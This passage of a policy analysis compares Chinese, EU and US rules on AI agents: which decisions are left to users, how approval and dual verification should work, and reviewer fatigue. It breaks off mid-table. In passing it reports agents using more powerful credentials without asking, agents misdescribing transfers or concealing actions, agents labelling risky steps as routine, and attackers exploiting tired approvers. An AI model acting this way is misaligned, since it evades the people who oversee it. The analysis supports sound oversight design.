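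The user's right to a final say is hardest to interpret when an agent's act is irreversible. A traveller can cancel a wrong booking for a small fee, but nobody can take back an email that the recipient has read, or a transfer to a seller who has disappeared. On a weak reading of clause 6, the user has the final say only over whatever is still left to decide, such as whether to complain. On a stronger reading, an agent may never take an irreversible decision alone, because that would take away the user's final say. The stronger reading fits the word "ultimate" better and would give the standard's drafters a usable test, but the agencies don't mention reversibility in the clause.

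Someone or something also has to classify each action while the agent is running, and an agent that does this itself can misclassify actions or bypass the check. On 6 November 2026 the China Industrial Internet Research Institute listed "unauthorised autonomous action" among ten risks of agents, according to People's Daily Online's *手机里预装的智能体要“持证上岗”了* (2026). The institute describes an agent that finds a more powerful credential and continues without asking the user. This can trigger a deletion and leaves no record of approval. 虎嗅网's *正在形成的一套agent行动许可系统* (2026), an essay on permissions for agents, proposes a separate software layer that checks every tool call before it runs, whatever the model has decided. This seems like sound engineering, but the layer still needs a list of which actions belong in which class, and clause 6 doesn't supply one.

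### Clause 11 and the sectors where agents work

Clause 11 sorts agents by where people use them and how much harm they could do. In "sensitive sectors and key industries", the cyberspace authorities and the sector's own regulator decide which uses to allow. They can require companies to file their agents with the authorities, have them tested, and recall defective ones. The clause does not specify how a company would recall software that is already running, though a forced update or a shutdown would be the natural equivalents.

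Agents for daily entertainment and office work get much lighter oversight. Their makers assess their own compliance and report information, and platforms and industry bodies handle most of the rest.

The agencies don't list the sensitive sectors. The best clue is Clause 3, which supports mandatory standards in healthcare, transport, media and public security. Geopolitechs also expects strict treatment for agents in finance, government approvals and the courts. There is no middle tier, so it is hard to say where an agent that sorts job applications would fall, because recruitment is a kind of office work but a bad decision can deny someone a job.

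At the Global Times seminar, Lü Benfu of the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences suggested sorting decisions instead by how much error is tolerable in each field. Lü argued that people can live with film recommendations that are right 80 percent of the time, but that even a 1 percent error rate is too high in law, finance and medicine. Error tolerance is a clearer test than "sensitive", although many human professionals would not meet the 1 percent limit either.

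A phone assistant that orders takeaway looks like a daily-life use, which under clause 11 alone would mean self-assessment, but a notice MIIT issued on 6 November adds requirements for phones, tablets and wearables with pre-installed agents. According to Xinhua's *工业和信息化部：加强智能体终端设备进网管理* (2026), makers must assess risks and, before upgrading devices already in use, have their plans reviewed by experts. An extract in 每日经济新闻's *工信部：加强智能体终端设备进网管理* (2026) adds that the devices must pass agent compatibility checks and a fraud-risk assessment, and that makers must report major changes and test again.

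MIIT could move quickly because phones already need its licence to connect to the public network. A notice ranks below a departmental rule, but this one has more force in practice than clause 11 because a phone maker can't sell a phone without the licence. Since the check is tied to the device, the same assistant running in a browser on an office computer would seem not to be covered.

### Buying from a supplier for 80,000 yuan

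Suppose the office manager of a small manufacturer tells an agent to find a packaging supplier, negotiate a price, sign the contract and pay up to 80,000 yuan (roughly $11,000). Clause 6 might sort the work like this:

| Step | Most likely class | What clause 6 leaves unanswered |
|---|---|---|
| Search for suppliers and compare prices | Agent alone | Very little |
| Send specifications and order volumes to suppliers | User's authorisation | Whether the original request already covers sharing company data |
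| Choose a supplier | Agent alone, if the manager set the criteria | Whether the manager must hear of the choice before the agent acts on it |
| Negotiate | User's authorisation, with a price ceiling | Whether the agent may make a binding offer |
| Sign the contract | User only, or user's authorisation | Which of the two applies, and whether the "user" is the manager or the company |
| Pay 80,000 yuan | At least the user's authorisation | Whether there is a sum above which only a person may pay |

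The class matters most for the last two rows, and Chinese lawyers have not settled how to classify them. 宁 (2026) reports in *你的AI助手要被App挡在门外？* that Chi Cheng, of the law firm King & Wood Mallesons, proposed sorting decisions by risk at a September seminar at Fudan University. Chi would let agents handle routine errands such as looking up information and booking tickets. For disposing of assets, or for acts that depend on a person's identity, the user would either act in person or confirm separately. The 80,000 yuan payment is clearly a disposal of assets, but because Chi allows either option, the proposal doesn't settle whether the payment is a user-only decision or an authorised one.

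Letting an agent negotiate alone is risky because it may commit the company to a contract before anyone signs. Under China's Civil Code, a sufficiently definite offer can become a contract when the other side accepts it, and an exchange of emails counts as writing. If the agent writes "we will take 10,000 boxes at 8 yuan each" and the supplier agrees, the company may already have a contract. Requiring human approval only for the signature is therefore probably too late.

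At the same seminar 包丁裕睿, who teaches law at Renmin University, suggested treating what an agent tells another party on the user's instructions as the user's own declaration, perhaps with an exception for major personal or property interests. Li Shigang of Fudan objected that people disagree about what is major, and that a vague exception would make ordinary transactions less secure. An order of 80,000 yuan is small for a large manufacturer but may equal a month's wages for several staff at a small one. A supplier who receives an acceptance from an agent can't easily tell which kind of customer the agent represents.

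A company can avoid some of this by writing the limits into the authorisation. 虎嗅网 describes permissions that software can read, with fields for who gave the authority, the budget and the expiry date. If the agent passes part of the job to another agent, the second gets no more authority than the first. The manager could set a budget of 80,000 yuan that expires on Friday. The budget has to cover the whole task, because an agent limited only to 10,000 yuan per payment could make eight payments.

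This still doesn't settle who the user is. If company policy lets the manager spend only 50,000 yuan, the manager's authorisation satisfies the wording of clause 6 but breaks the company's rules. The word "user" fits someone with a phone assistant much better than an employee who instructs an agent to spend the employer's money.

Clause 11 places the agent under the lightest form of supervision because buying packaging is office work, even though two of its steps are among the most sensitive under clause 6. An agent that only summarised patients' notes in a hospital could face filing and testing, despite making no purchases.

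### What a judge may not hand over

Courts have gone furthest in specifying which decisions belong in the user-only class. In May 2026 the Shenzhen Intermediate People's Court, the Shenzhen Research Institute of Big Data, Tsinghua University's institute for internet justice and the law faculty of the University of Hong Kong published a guide to agents in courts. Meng and Liu (2026) drafted the guide, *司法领域智能体技术应用指南*, for the group. It offers judges, court staff and developers common principles but does not have the force of law.

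Its basic rule is that the judge decides and the agent executes (法官决策、智能体执行). Agents may serve documents, enter data in bulk and answer simple queries. Other uses are subject to four prohibitions: courts must not delegate decision-making powers, feed agents unvetted data, let them use uncertified tools, or bypass security barriers.

The ban on delegation requires the judge to decide which evidence to accept, what happened, which law applies and how the case ends. Meng and Liu give the example of a judge who tells an agent to "generate a judgment", which hides the fact-finding and legal reasoning that lead to it. They want the software to block such requests, along with "one-click" conclusions and suggested rulings. A person must confirm every key decision in a workflow with several steps.

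The rule for judges is stricter than clause 6 of the Agent Opinions, where the user-only class appears to protect users by reserving certain choices for them. A judge has no right to delegate the decision in a case, however convenient that would be, because the parties are entitled to a decision by a judge. The Supreme People's Court had already taken this position in a 2022 opinion, under which AI may never replace a judge in deciding a case, however advanced the technology becomes. If the mandatory standard extends this rule to other professions, "only the user" could come to mean that users must make the decision themselves and may not delegate it.

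Helping a judge is still hard to separate from deciding the case. Meng and Liu allow the system to provide decision support throughout a case but forbid it to suggest a ruling. An agent that picks five precedents, all favouring the plaintiff, can steer the judge towards the plaintiff without writing a recommendation. Confirmation by the judge helps only if the judge also looks at other precedents.

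EU law is unusually close to the Shenzhen guide here, because both separate clerical work from judging. Annex III of the AI Act classes AI that helps judges research and interpret facts and law as high-risk, while recital 61 excludes purely administrative help such as anonymising judgments. The recital also calls for the final decision to remain "a human-driven activity", but recitals only guide interpretation and create no duties of their own.

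### Whose permission a phone agent needs

Clause 6 covers the relationship between a user and an agent. Phone agents also involve a third party, the company whose app the agent operates. In the official Q&A, the Cyberspace Administration of China listed phone assistants first among the products that prompted the Agent Opinions.

An agent can operate an app in two main ways. It can use an interface that the app's developer has opened to it, or it can read the screen and imitate a user's taps. The second method works with almost any app and needs no cooperation from the developer.

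ByteDance, the owner of Douyin and TikTok, chose screen control for the Doubao assistant on a phone it launched with ZTE in December 2025. 刘 (2026), in *Meta和豆包手机，都在解决一个世界性难题*, reports that WeChat, Alipay, Taobao and several banks' apps soon restricted logins or functions on the phone. The companies cited account security, risk control and their terms of use. They also had a commercial reason, since a user who lets an agent pick a restaurant no longer scrolls past the advertisements.

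ByteDance tried again on 14 September 2026 with a consumer version and a protocol called SAEP. Developers can refuse all automated operation or only certain actions, such as screenshots, simulated typing or changes to content, according to 凤凰网's *豆包手机助手推出GUI合作协议 支持第三方应用自主选择* (2026). For 30 days, the assistant operated only built-in apps, ByteDance's own apps and those that had agreed. Some owners of the earlier phone could no longer use the assistant to call a taxi or order food, according to 中国企业家's *豆包手机，先踩了一脚刹车* (2026).

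The notice period ended on 14 October, and ByteDance began to let its phone assistant operate other apps, except those that had refused, including apps from Alibaba and Tencent (凤凰网, *豆包手机助手屏幕自动化协议公示期满，放开权限，阿里腾讯系App拒绝*, 2026). Critics had objected from the start that SAEP treats silence as consent. 虎嗅网's *豆包手机，给大家留了30天冷静期* (2026) compares this to a neighbour walking in because you didn't lock the door, and points out that the assistant still holds system-level powers that apps have no technical means to resist.

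The blocking companies in effect want double authorisation (双重授权), which means the agent needs permission from both the user and the app. A law scholar at Wuhan University, writing in 央广网's *AI智能体的数据授权谁说了算* (2026), traces the rule to court decisions under the general clause of China's Anti-Unfair Competition Law. Judges were deciding individual disputes between companies after the harm had happened, and the scholar thinks they never meant to require every agent to get permission in advance. The law's 2025 revision instead bans improper conduct, such as getting data by fraud or by breaking technical protections.

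The scholar's best argument is that if users may tap a button in their own account to book a flight, it is strange for the same tap to become unlawful when their agent makes it. Requiring the app owner's permission in every case would also let the owner decide whether a competing agent can enter the market. Under the scholar's proposal, a user's clear and specific authorisation would be enough to give an agent access within that user's own account. Authorisation to buy a high-speed rail ticket would cover searching, choosing a seat and paying, but not reading chat messages.

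Supporters of double authorisation have a good reply where other people's data is involved. Xu Ke gave the example of a user who asks an assistant to suggest a restaurant while chatting with a friend. The assistant reads the conversation, so its provider receives the friend's messages without the friend's consent. The user can't give that consent for the friend. Strictly speaking, WeChat can't either, but it can at least refuse on the friend's behalf.

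Finance is the other exception. Several speakers at the Fudan seminar opposed a general permit but accepted extra checks for payments and other sensitive transactions. A voluntary financial-industry standard already goes further. According to 虎嗅网, it bars agents from reading or operating a financial app's screens without the institution's authorisation. Its drafters include major banks, Ant, Huawei and Volcano Engine, ByteDance's cloud business.

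Chinese opponents of double authorisation also cite two foreign cases, though both give them only limited support. In August 2026 a US appeals court lifted a preliminary injunction that Amazon had won against Perplexity, whose browser agent shops with the user's login. The judges reasoned that the user was accessing Amazon. That reasoning is a defence to a claim of computer trespass, but it does not oblige Amazon to serve agents, and on 20 September Amazon blocked Meta's new Muse assistant. In June the European Commission ordered Meta to restore rival AI assistants' access to WhatsApp, but this was an interim measure in a case about abuse of market dominance, so an app without market power would have no such duty.

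MIIT's November notice slightly favours the apps, because it encourages developers to declare whether agents may call their apps, which is close to what SAEP already does. Such declarations will settle the dispute only if phone makers must respect them and everyone knows whether agents may call an app when its developer has declared nothing. Some of the rivals are at least talking to each other. According to People's Daily Online, Tencent, Alibaba and Douyin were all among the founders of the November self-discipline pact, which covers trust and connections between agents.

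Alipay and WeChat set different limits on what their agents may do alone, according to Zhang Ying's comparison in 虎嗅网's *阿宝、小微和豆包* (2026). Alipay's agent can by default use all the mini-programs inside Alipay and read the user's bills and orders, unless the user switches off these permissions one by one. It asks for separate confirmation before payments or medical insurance transactions. WeChat's agent needs the developer's consent and then the user's, and it will not post to a user's social feed or send mass messages, which leaves those actions to the user alone. Clause 6 neither requires nor rules out either company's choices.

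### Oversight that grows with risk in the EU

Article 14(3) of the EU AI Act requires oversight measures to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use" of a high-risk system. An agent that ranks job applicants and rejects the bottom half by itself therefore needs stronger oversight than one that only ranks them. The provider must build the measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

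Article 14(3) of the EU AI Act sets a sliding scale for human oversight and doesn't reserve any class of decisions for people. It covers only high-risk systems, and autonomy alone doesn't put a system in that category. For example, a supplier agent could sign contracts without supervision and still fall outside the high-risk uses listed in Annex III.

The Act does consider how much a system contributes to a decision, but it uses this to classify the whole system, whereas Clause 6 would sort the steps inside it. Under Article 6(3), a system used in an Annex III field can avoid the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk, for example because it does a narrow procedural task or prepares for a human assessment. A tool that only converts CVs into a standard format could qualify. The exemption does not apply if the system profiles people.

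### Rights of the person on the receiving end

The job applicant's protection comes from data protection law, which is fairly similar in the EU and China. Clause 6 gives the applicant no protection because the applicant is not the agent's user.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. Where the basis is a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their view and contest the result. In the SCHUFA case of December 2023, the EU's highest court held that a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. Having a human make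 the final decision therefore doesn't always exempt a company from Article 22.

China's equivalent, Article 24 of the Personal Information Protection Law, requires automated decisions to be transparent and fair and bans unreasonable differences in the prices offered to different people. On paper, its right to refuse an automated decision is broader than the GDPR right because it has no matching list of exceptions. But Article 24 gives no explicit right to have a human reconsider the case, so it is less clear what a person gets by refusing.

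Both rights cover only decisions made "solely" by automated means (the Chinese text uses an equivalent word), so if a recruiter clicks "confirm" on 300 rejections in ten minutes, the employer can argue that a human decided. Both also concern decisions about people, so they would rarely help a packaging company that lost the 80,000 yuan order to a rival.

### High-impact AI in the US government

The White House memorandum M-25-21 classifies a federal agency's use of AI as "high-impact" when the system's output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. The memorandum lists areas such as civil rights, access to housing, credit and employment, health, and critical infrastructure, and presumes certain uses to be high-impact. Agencies had a year from April 2025 to apply minimum practices to high-impact uses, including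 testing before deployment, an impact assessment and human oversight. An agency's chief AI officer can waive some of these practices in writing.

Much like Article 6(3) in the EU, the memorandum's "principal basis" test is about decisions, but its result is a label for a use. Once an agency has labelled an agent that handles benefit claims as high-impact, the memorandum doesn't specify which steps the agent may take alone.

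No US federal law gives individuals a general right like the one in Article 22 of the GDPR. California comes closest among the states. From January 2027, its privacy regulations let consumers opt out of some automated decisions, such as those about lending, housing and jobs. A business need not offer the opt-out if it qualifies for an exception, for instance by letting consumers appeal to a human.

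The difference between sorting decisions and sorting uses becomes clearer when the supplier agent and a hiring agent go through the same rules:

| Rule | Agent pays a supplier 80,000 yuan | Agent rejects a job applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Opinions, clause 6 | Probably needs the user's authorisation | The employer is the user, and may be able to leave the decision to the agent |
| Agent Opinions, clause 11 | Low-risk office use | Unclear |
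| EU AI Act | Not high-risk | High-risk, so Article 14(3) will apply |
| GDPR Article 22 and China's Article 24 | Normally irrelevant if the supplier is a company | Apply if the agent decides alone and the effect is serious enough |
| M-25-21 | Applies only to federal agencies; an ordinary purchase is unlikely to be high-impact | Probably high-impact if the employer is a federal agency |

China's scheme covers the payment because it starts from what the agent does on the user's behalf, while the EU and US schemes cover the rejection because they start from what the system does to other people. China also sorts uses, in clause 11, but has no list yet. EU law protects payments separately by requiring banks to authenticate the payer for most electronic transfers, whether or not an AI is involved. That check would confirm that the money came from the right company, but not that anyone there wanted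 to buy 10,000 boxes.

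## When a person must approve or correct an agent's action

Approval means that a person consents to a particular action before the agent carries it out. If an agent orders 10,000 boxes for 80,000 yuan, the bank can confirm that the money left the right company's account, but only someone at the company can confirm that the company wanted 10,000 boxes. Clause 6 of the Agent Opinions implies that some decisions need approval, but the agencies left the procedure to later documents.

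A workable approval procedure must specify what triggers a check, what the approver sees, who may approve, and what the agent does if nobody answers. Chinese drafters have written most about triggers and very little about unanswered requests.

### The Chinese texts so far

*TC260 Released Cybersecurity Standard Practice Guideline*, a notice from USITO, a trade association for US technology companies, describes the Deployment Guide as support for individuals and organisations that assess, deploy, operate and retire agents. The notice covers the guide's purpose and the laws behind it but gives no rules on when a person must approve an agent's action.

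The guide probably began as a draft about OpenClaw, an open-source agent that became very popular in China in early 2026 under the nickname "lobster" (龙虾). OpenClaw can run system commands, open files and control a browser on its owner's computer, and it takes instructions through chat apps such as WeChat. MLex's *China's cybersecurity standards body issues draft guidance on OpenClaw AI agent* reports that TC260 issued a draft on a Tuesday about deploying and using "OpenClaw class" agents. Digital Policy Alert dates the consultation on the Deployment Guide from 31 March 2026, also a Tuesday, to 15 April. The matching subject and weekday suggest that TC260 broadened the draft to cover agents in general.

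A 2026 guide from the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA) gives more detailed approval rules for OpenClaw-type agents. The guide is voluntary and separate from the TC260 draft. Its main writers were CAICT, which is a state research institute, and companies including Tencent Cloud, Baidu and Huawei, so it at least shows what large vendors consider workable.

The draft mandatory standard should eventually matter more. *SAC/TC260 First Standards Week of 2026* (2026), a report by SESEC, a European-funded project that follows Chinese standards, lists "human intervention for high-risk operations" among the technical provisions of the proposal WG9 discussed in early April. That could mean approval before an action, interruption during it, or either. WG9 held this discussion before the project won formal approval, so the drafters may have changed the wording since.

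TC260's July draft on agent interaction covers how agents deal with each other and with outside tools. MLex's *China seeks views on AI agent interaction security standard* (2026) mentions identity authentication and access control but not human approval. Approval would be useful there too, because two authenticated agents could still agree on an order that no person wanted. For example, a supplier's sales agent might offer the manufacturer's agent a lower price for twice the quantity.

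### What triggers a check

AIIA wants a person to confirm high-risk operations, such as deleting or changing important files and key settings, transferring funds, and sending sensitive data outside. It asks providers to add confirmation steps for rewriting data and running scripts, and to keep high-risk tools switched off by default. Its reason is that deletions and transfers are hard to undo, so an error can quickly cause a loss if no person checks first.

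A guide on assistant agents is stricter for financial services, where it requires human review of every operation involving funds, according to 新华网's *《智能助手类智能体安全分级规范与建设指南》发布* (2026). The guide is voluntary, so a company has to carry out these reviews only if it wants to claim that it follows the guide. 新华网 helped write the guide, so its article is closer to an announcement than an assessment.

Such lists of technical operations can miss the action with the greatest legal effect, as the packaging order shows. Paying the supplier is a transfer of funds, and the company's order volumes might count as sensitive data. But the email ordering 10,000 boxes may already bind the company, even though it deletes nothing, moves no money and may reveal nothing secret.

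The mandatory standard may have the same weakness because, as 宜 reports, its drafters want requirements that laboratories can test. A laboratory can easily check whether an agent pauses before a bank transfer, but checking whether the agent recognises that an ordinary email amounts to an offer is much harder.

AIIA leaves users to list high-risk operations and grade the risks. Its definition of a user includes individuals. A bank has staff who can draw up such a list, but few people who install OpenClaw at home will do so before using it. A common scale would help them. TC260 proposed eight new standards in a research report, including one on classifying agent applications by security, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026).

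### What the approver sees

Suppose the office manager's phone shows the message "Confirm payment to supplier?" with two buttons. The manager can approve the payment but can't tell whether the agent chose the right supplier or ordered ten times too many boxes. A useful request would show the recipient, account, amount and quantity, and whether the company can cancel afterwards. It would also let the manager correct the order from 10,000 boxes to 1,000 without starting again.

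AIIA asks that companies be able to trace each authorisation, identify the person responsible and verify what the agent then did, but it does not list what an approval request should contain. These requirements mostly help an investigator after something has gone wrong. Verification could also prevent harm if software compared the approved action with the one the agent was about to take and, for example, blocked a payment if the account number had changed since approval.

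If the agent writes the approval request, a hijacked agent can describe a transfer to a criminal as a routine supplier payment. The cases listed in TC260's Framework 3.0 include models that concealed what they had done. The request should therefore take the amount and recipient directly from the instruction that will go to the bank, and show the agent's explanation separately. None of the Chinese provisions described here requires or recommends this.

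### Who may approve

AIIA asks organisations to name a responsible person for each level of risk and to set how long each authorisation lasts. For example, an office manager might approve payments up to 50,000 yuan, and the finance director anything larger. An expiry date prevents an approval given for one order in March from still authorising payments in June.

AIIA also forbids shared accounts. If five people share a login, the log doesn't show which of them approved an action. Because OpenClaw connects to chat apps, someone who steals the manager's chat account could also send the agent a task and then approve it. A separate channel for approvals, such as a company app with its own login, would make this harder.

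AIIA does not require the responsible person to be competent. It lists poor security awareness among staff as a risk, but its checklist has no item on training approvers. In a small company, the named person could be whoever installed the agent.

### Two people, or two checks?

A separate TC260 working group on data security, WG8, has discussed a proposed standard on how agents process data. According to SESEC, the standard would require stronger controls, including "mandatory human dual verification where necessary", in high-impact scenarios involving critical infrastructure, state authorities or automated high-risk operations.

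Dual verification might mean that two people each check the action, or that one person confirms it twice, for example by pressing a button and then entering a password. The second reading is plausible because Chinese apps commonly ask the same user for a "second confirmation" (二次确认). Dual verification is required only "where necessary", and SESEC doesn't report who decides when that is.

The number of people reviewing an action makes a large difference. Suppose, for illustration, that a reviewer misses one bad action in ten. Two reviewers working independently would both miss it one time in a hundred (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01). If the second reviewer just trusts the first, the pair still misses about one in ten, and asking the same tired person twice probably helps little more. Asking one person twice does protect against an accidental tap, but misleading requests are a much bigger problem.

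The European Union is clearer about how many people must check a result, but applies its rule to far fewer systems. Article 14(5) of the AI Act covers remote biometric identification, such as a camera system that matches faces in a crowd against a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. Recital 73 allows the two to come from different organisations and one of them to be the system's operator. EU or national law can lift the requirement for police, migration, border and asylum uses on the ground that two checks would be disproportionate, so many of the likely users could be exempt.

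An agent that opens a dam's floodgates would fall outside Article 14(5), but WG8's proposal might cover it. Neither rule applies yet, because the Chinese rule is still a proposal and the EU rule applies only from December 2027 under the timetable agreed in May.

### If nobody answers

AIIA does not specify what an agent should do when the person who must approve an action is unavailable, and SESEC reports no rule on this for the draft mandatory standard or WG8's proposal. For example, if an agent finds a good price at 11 p.m., the offer expires at midnight and the manager is asleep, the agent could let the offer lapse, ask somebody else, or treat silence as consent. A requirement for human confirmation implies that the agent should wait, but a product designer could add a timer that approves the action after ten minutes and call it a confirmation step.

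In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), ASD's ACSC and its US and allied counterparts recommend that agents stop and escalate to human reviewers by default in uncertain situations, and that they take no high-impact action without prior approval. Together, these recommendations mean that an agent should not treat a reviewer's silence as approval. Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act has the same effect for biometric matches, because the deployer may not act on a match until two people have confirmed it.

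Waiting for a person is sometimes unsafe. An agent that manages cooling in a data centre may do more damage by pausing for an absent engineer than by switching on a spare pump. For such tasks, a company should choose and approve a safe fallback in advance instead of relying on a general rule that the agent must stop. The 11 p.m. purchase is an easier case because the company loses only a discount by waiting.

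### Why the takeover duty disappeared

China's rules on humanlike AI services show how hard it can be to require a person to be available. CAC's December 2025 draft would have required a member of the provider's staff to take over the conversation in high-risk situations, such as when a user expressed thoughts of suicide.

The final Interim Measures, in force since July, soften the duty. In AI Safety in China's translation, Article 13 requires providers to "take necessary intervention measures including relevant assistance" and to contact a guardian or emergency contact. A provider might now meet part of the duty with automatic messages offering a crisis line, although the "necessary" measures could still require a human in the worst cases.

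Concordia AI, which publishes the newsletter, thinks the regulators removed requirements that industry would have struggled to meet at scale. This explanation is Concordia's, not CAC's, but it is plausible. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. At that rate, a companion service with 10 million weekly users would need people to take over conversations with 15,000 of them every week, at all hours. At the same time, the regulators strengthened the protection of children and banned virtual partners for minors.

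The same pressure could affect the mandatory standard on agents. SESEC reports that participants in the April discussion objected to binding rules while the technology is immature and the definition of an agent is unclear. Some worried that early rules would hold back innovation. But approval costs a provider much less than takeover does, because the user usually gives it. Companies therefore have less reason to oppose a rule that an agent must ask before it transfers money, as long as the standard doesn't require them to staff a control room.

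### How the EU equips the overseer

Article 14(4) of the EU AI Act lists what the provider of a high-risk system must enable its human overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". Article 26(2) then requires the deployer to choose suitable people. Set beside the closest Chinese provisions, the duties look like this:

| EU AI Act | What the EU requires | Closest Chinese provision | Main difference |
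|---|---|---|---|
| Article 14(4)(a) | Overseers can understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for faults | AIIA asks providers to disclose risks clearly and supply monitoring tools; SESEC lists "dynamic monitoring" in the draft mandatory standard | AIIA does not require the approver to understand the system |
| Article 14(4)(b) | Overseers can stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on the system | None in AIIA's guide or SESEC's account | The EU names the problem |
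| Article 14(4)(c) | Overseers can interpret the output correctly | AIIA asks for verifiable actions and a visual record of behaviour | China's version concerns actions more than their meaning |
| Article 14(4)(d) | Overseers can decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Clause 6 of the Agent Opinions gives users the final say | The EU spells out the powers |
| Article 14(5) | Two people separately confirm a biometric match | WG8's proposed "human dual verification" | China's scope is wider, but the number of people is unclear |
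| Article 26(2) | Overseers have competence, training, authority and support | AIIA asks for a responsible person at each risk level | AIIA sets no test of competence |

Article 14(4) gives overseers more information and clearer powers than the Chinese texts do, but it does not require the system to wait for their approval. An agent that sorts job applications could reject 300 people overnight without breaking Article 14(4), if the recruiter understands how it works and can reverse the rejections in the morning. Under AIIA's approach, the agent would pause before a listed operation whether or not the approver understood it. But AIIA's examples don't include rejecting an applicant, so the employer would have to add that to its own list.

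Even if the recruiter withdraws a rejection, some applicants may have accepted another job by then. For actions like this, the power in Article 14(4)(d) is most useful before the system sends anything, and a provider could meet the duty by building in a delay. Article 14(3) gives the provider a reason to do so, because it requires stronger oversight as risk and autonomy grow.

The words "authority" and "support" in Article 26(2) cover problems that training doesn't fix. A junior recruiter may see that an agent is rejecting good candidates but have no power to stop using it. Another may have the power but only ten minutes a day to oversee the agent. Either recruiter's employer would have trouble showing that it complied with Article 26(2), but would meet AIIA's guide if it had named the recruiter as the responsible person.

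### What the US requires and recommends

White House memorandum M-25-21 requires federal agencies that use high-impact AI to ensure human oversight, intervention and accountability suited to the use, and a fail-safe where practicable. Operators need enough training to interpret the system's output and act on it. People harmed by a decision should have access to timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate.

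The appeal is a way to correct a decision, and the Chinese approval provisions have no equivalent. A claims officer who approves 100 refusals a day may not notice that an agent has misread one applicant's income, but the applicant will. The appeal only helps people who know about it, and it comes after the refusal has taken effect.

M-25-21 does not list actions that must wait for approval. An agency could let an agent suspend a payment and have an officer review the case the next day, if it judged this suitable. The agency's own impact assessment therefore matters much more than the memorandum's general wording.

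The allied guidance is closer to the Chinese documents because it deals directly with agents. It creates no legal duties. NCSC-NZ, New Zealand's cyber security centre, dates it to 1 May 2026. The US co-authors are the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the National Security Agency, and the others come from Australia, Canada and Britain.

ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend human checkpoints wherever an error would have serious consequences, such as system resets, outbound network traffic and the deletion of critical records. Organisations should grade actions by likely impact, probability and reversibility. This works better than a fixed list of operations because it would flag the 10,000-box email for review, provided the company recognised that a binding offer is hard to withdraw.

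They also insist that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, decide when an action needs approval. Otherwise, an agent could label a risky step as routine in order to finish a task. AIIA's graded list has much the same effect. The agencies also want organisations to test regularly whether an agent can get around human approval, a step missing from AIIA's checklist.

In one of their examples, an insider asks an agent to install a security patch and, "while you are at it", clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it, and the deletion removes evidence. Under the guidance, requests to delete logs should go into quarantine until a person has reviewed them. Approving the patch should not count as approving the deletion, even though both requests arrived in the same message.

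The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, yet much of their guidance is about approving high-impact actions. They probably expect organisations to ignore the advice, or expect low-risk agents to drift into riskier work. They recommend controls to prevent that drift.

### Two hundred minutes of approvals

Take an invented but plausible company whose agents carry out 2,000 actions a day. If 5 percent need approval, the company has 100 requests to review. At two minutes each, that makes 200 minutes, or three hours and 20 minutes of somebody's working day. The total is sensitive to small changes:

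| Illustrative case, 2,000 actions a day | Requests | Total review time |
|---|---|---|
| 5% need approval, two minutes each | 100 | 200 minutes |
| The same, with two people checking each request | 100 | 400 minutes |
| 20% need approval, two minutes each | 400 | 800 minutes |
| 1% need approval, two minutes each | 20 | 40 minutes |
| 5% need approval, ten seconds each | 100 | About 17 minutes |

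The last row shows the dangerous case, because a reviewer who spends only ten seconds on each request saves about three hours a day. The log looks the same unless it also records review times. An employer that gives the reviewer 15 minutes for the task has in effect chosen nine-second reviews, whatever its policy says about careful checking.

*AI Standards for Global Impact*, a report from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, warns that too many requests for intervention can cause decision fatigue in people overseeing systems with several agents. They may then rush approvals and check requests less carefully until oversight fails. An attacker could exploit this by provoking dozens of harmless requests before the harmful one.

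Fatigue is only part of the difficulty. If just one of the 100 requests is bad, the reviewer learns from the other 99 that the right answer is nearly always yes. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found a similar effect in a 2005 laboratory study in which people searched cluttered images for tools. Participants missed about 7 percent of the tools when half of the images contained one, but about 30 percent when only one image in a hundred did. The exact figures won't apply to approving payments, which is a different task, but they suggest that as an agent improves and its errors become rarer, a reviewer may miss a larger share of them.

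Of the rules compared here, only the EU's explicitly mention this problem. Article 14(4)(b) of the AI Act requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of "automation bias". But awareness won't give the recruiter more time, and the Act doesn't limit how many outputs one person may oversee. Article 26(2) may help more in practice because it requires deployers to give overseers "necessary support", which is hard to reconcile with assigning one employee 800 minutes of review.

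M-25-21 addresses overreliance only indirectly, through training and the requirement for suitable oversight. ASD's ACSC and its partners warn that agents can outpace human monitoring, but neither they nor AIIA discuss tired approvers. SESEC mentions "over-reliance on AI" as a subject of debate in China, but in connection with the planned standard on humanlike services. That debate concerns users who depend too much on the service, rather than people who approve an agent's actions without reading them.

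The simplest remedy is to ask for approval less often. AIIA's time-limited authorisations could help if the manager approved a week's purchases from a known supplier, up to a fixed total, instead of each order. In the example, cutting the share of actions that need approval from 5 to 1 percent would save 160 minutes a day, but it would also let 80 more actions through without individual review, so the company would need good reasons to think they were safe.

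Software could do some of the checking. The allied agencies suggest approval by several agents for moderate-stakes actions, and by both agents and a person for high-stakes ones. This would reduce the reviewer's load, but agents built on the same model may make the same mistake, and a person who sees that three agents have already agreed has even less reason to look closely. A company could measure how often reviewers miss bad requests by occasionally inserting harmless fake ones that they ought to refuse. If a reviewer approves most of these, the approval step is not working, and the company can reduce the reviewer's workload before a real transfer goes wrong.

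## How a person stops an agent, takes over or undoes its work

Even a careful reviewer will sometimes approve a bad action. Suppose the office manager approves the packaging order and notices three minutes later that it is for 10,000 boxes instead of 1,000. The agent has already emailed the supplier and paid 80,000 yuan. The manager can pause the agent, take over its task, roll back its work or shut it down, but only taking over offers much chance of getting the money back.

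### What each kind of intervention can repair

| Intervention | Effect on the agent | Message already sent | Money already moved |
|---|---|---|---|
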